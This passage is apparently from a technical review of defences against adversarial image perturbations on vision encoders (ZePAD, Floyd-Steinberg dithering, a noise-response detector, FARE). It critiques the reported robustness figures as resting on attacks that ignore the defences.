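The results don't fully support the claim of "zero sacrifice". In the tests with encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell in 10 of the 22 cases on CIFAR-10 and STL10, by up to 3.83 points. Average clean accuracy over the eleven encoders hardly changed, from 93.3% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.6% to 82.5% on STL10, so "little sacrifice on average" would be accurate.

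Clean accuracy rose on four other datasets, often by a large margin. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the baseline ranged from 58% to 73% depending on the public encoder, while ZePAD scored between 94% and 95% with all eleven. Such uniform results suggest that the locally trained encoder accounts for most of ZePAD's accuracy on clean images. A fairer baseline would be that encoder alone, since the comparison would show how much the two robust encoders help or hurt.

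The attack settings matter more. Lei and colleagues assume an attacker who computes perturbations on a public encoder and relies on them transferring to the system the defender has built from it. They report gains in robust accuracy of up to 73.86%. But this attacker doesn't optimise against the fine-tuned encoders, the local encoder or the rule that combines them, so the test resembles the one in which FARE appeared to lose nothing.

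An informed attacker would look for a perturbation that makes one encoder confidently wrong and the others unsure. The local encoder is the obvious target, because it has never trained on perturbed images. Lei and colleagues expect it to have low confidence on such images, but a label attack can make a model very confident. In one of the dithering examples from Belousov and colleagues, a model labels an attacked picture of a dog "cat" with a probability that rounds to 100%. The local encoder's weights may be private, which would make this attack harder, but the defence would then rely partly on secrecy.

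### Dithering the input

Belousov and colleagues filter the image with Floyd-Steinberg dithering before it reaches the encoder, which they leave unchanged. This old printing technique represents shades with a few levels of colour. It visits the pixels in order, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it hasn't visited yet.

In a simplified version, all of the rounding error is added to the next pixel. For example, suppose five pixels have the value 0.2 and the allowed levels are 0, 0.5 and 1. The first pixel is rounded to 0, and its error of 0.2 raises the second to 0.4, which is rounded to 0.5. Repeating this gives 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, whose average is still 0.2, whereas plain rounding would turn all five pixels black. If an attacker raises the first pixel to 0.21, the output stays the same. The filter thus removes many small changes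 but preserves the overall brightness of each area. A Gaussian blur can then smooth out the dots.

The main tests used DINOv2 ViT-S/14 with an l-infinity bound of 3/255. The table gives classification accuracy on PascalVOC in per cent. The last column gives the worst result for attacks that simulate quantisation:

| Filter | Clean | PGD | SIA | SIA, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |
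| Blur only | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| 3 levels | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| 3 levels and blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| 4 levels | 93.3 | 84.8 | 55.4 | 45.9 |
| 8 levels | 93.7 | 56.5 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 78.0 |

Diffusion denoising uses an image generator to remove the perturbation. It is about as robust as three levels with blur, but its clean accuracy is 10 points lower. Using three levels with blur lowers clean performance by 4 points for classification and 7 for segmentation.

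For image retrieval, Belousov and colleagues used a drift attack on the embedding. A filter with three levels and blur lowered the clean score from 84.5% to 77.1% but raised the score under SIA from 0.6% to 71.7%, or to 70.8% under the informed version of the attack. The filter did less harm to larger encoders. ViT-L with three levels and no blur scored 88.9% under ordinary SIA, the same as with no attack or filter, but the larger encoders weren't tested against the informed attack.

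The informed attack is weaker than its name suggests. It quantises the image at every step or half of the time, using a straight-through estimator for the gradient, but its description doesn't include the blur. Blurring is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so its gradient is exact and easy to compute. An attacker who included it would favour broad, smooth changes that survive averaging. In the "blur only" row, the attack as described omits the blur and simulates quantisation, which that defence doesn't use. Such an omission would produce the small drops for the blurred versions that Belousov and colleagues take as a sign of resilience.

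Other results suggest that the attack was poorly optimised. Quantising at every step raised the unprotected model's accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 91.6%. With ten levels and no blur, the defended model scored 3.7% under the informed attack and 2.1% under the ordinary one. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the informed attack should lower accuracy at least as much. The accuracy under a well-optimised informed attack is therefore unknown and could be much lower than 77%.

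Belousov and colleagues also tested PaliGemma, attacking the output of its SigLIP encoder at 3/255. Dithering with four levels and no blur lowered accuracy on number questions from 72.7% to 66.0% on clean images and raised it from 32.4% to 55.7% under SIA. They present no informed attack for this model. They argue that a filter is needed because adversarial training would require retraining the whole vision-language model, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo worked with FARE's retrained encoder while their other parts stayed frozen. Dithering still has the practical advantage of requiring no retraining.

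### Measuring the response to noise

A defender who receives an image can't measure how far an attack has moved its embedding, because that would require the clean original. But the defender can add noise to the received image and measure how far the embedding moves in response. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, call this movement latent drift:

τ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x + n)‖

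where n is random noise. For an attacked image, x already contains the perturbation. This quantity differs from the drift that an attack causes, so the name used below is noise response.

When noise is added to images, the CLIP embeddings of attacked images move slightly less than those of clean images if the noise is weak, but much further if it is strong. Earlier work used the smaller movement under weak noise to detect attacks. Malik and colleagues suggest that an attack puts the embedding in a small, isolated region. They think weak noise leaves it there, while strong noise disrupts the perturbation and lets the embedding move back towards those of clean images.

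Suppose an attack moves an embedding from (10, 0) to (4, 8), a drift of 10. Strong noise might move the clean embedding to (9, 2), a noise response of 2.2, and the attacked one to (8, 3), a response of 6.4. The attacked embedding's response is larger because the noise undoes part of the attack. Weak noise may undo little of it, so an attacked embedding can have a small noise response even though the attack has moved it a long way.

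One defence tests each image with strong noise. If the response to the noise exceeds a threshold, the system applies an existing defence, and otherwise it uses CLIP as usual. One existing defence runs a counterattack that pushes the embedding away from its current position. Another moves the embedding towards the average embedding of several noisy copies of the image. Both reduce accuracy on clean images, so the system preserves that accuracy by applying them only when necessary.

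Malik and colleagues tested this with a 100-step label attack at 4/255 on eight datasets with closely related classes. They report the mean of clean and attacked accuracy. The test with strong noise raised this mean from 65.7% to 71.4% for the counterattack and from 68.4% to 73.2% for the averaging method. On ImageNet and four of its variants, the mean rose from 56.1% to 66.2% and from 62.1% to 67.6%, respectively. A mean of 71.4% could consist of 80% and 62.8% or of 75% and 67.8%, so these figures alone don't show how much clean accuracy was lost.

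The pattern also appeared with other kinds of noise, at bounds from 1/255 to 8/255, and for attacks with different objectives. It largely disappeared in adversarially trained CLIP models. The test therefore seems to detect a weakness of ordinary encoders, and adding it to a FARE encoder would probably help little.

The attack behind these gains uses CLIP's own scores and ignores the noise test. An informed attacker could add the noise response to the loss and solve

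maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − λ · average of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ + n)‖²

where the average is over many draws of n and λ sets the weight of the second term. Every part of this has a usable gradient. The attacker would face a real difficulty, because the embedding has to stay displaced under noise of 48/255, twelve times the attack's own bound. Whether a perturbation of 4/255 can do this is the main question about the defence, and the gains against the ordinary attack can't answer it.

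### Supervised ViT and DeiT

The training defences with the best evidence, FARE, LORE and the tokenizer method, have results on image-text encoders, DINOv2 and tokenizers, but not on standard supervised ViT or DeiT classifiers. Dithering has been tested on DINOv2 and SigLIP, and the noise test on CLIP. The encoders in ZePAD's tests are named only by training method, such as SimCLR, MoCo and DINO, and none is listed as a supervised ViT or DeiT classifier.

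FARE's loss could also be used on a DeiT. The frozen copy would be the original DeiT, and the original classification head could stay in place. For a distilled DeiT, the loss would have to cover both the class token and the distillation token. The drop in clean accuracy is hard to predict, as it varied widely even between two sizes of DINOv2.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares FARE with several encoders, including an adversarially trained ViT-B/16. It tests them inside a multimodal model and reports task scores, which don't show how far the embeddings moved. For supervised models, the attention penalty of Yudin and colleagues and the neuron damping of Islam and colleagues provide some evidence, but the first was tested with a label attack and the second wasn't tested against an attacker who knew about the defence.

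*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests a supervised ViT-B/16, but its "adversarial" images contain ordinary blur or random noise, not optimised perturbations. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but had almost no effect on noisy ones, and training on noise didn't help with blur. If robustness doesn't carry over between two such simple changes, there is little reason to expect it to extend to a drift attack, which searches for whatever direction the model is still sensitive to after training.
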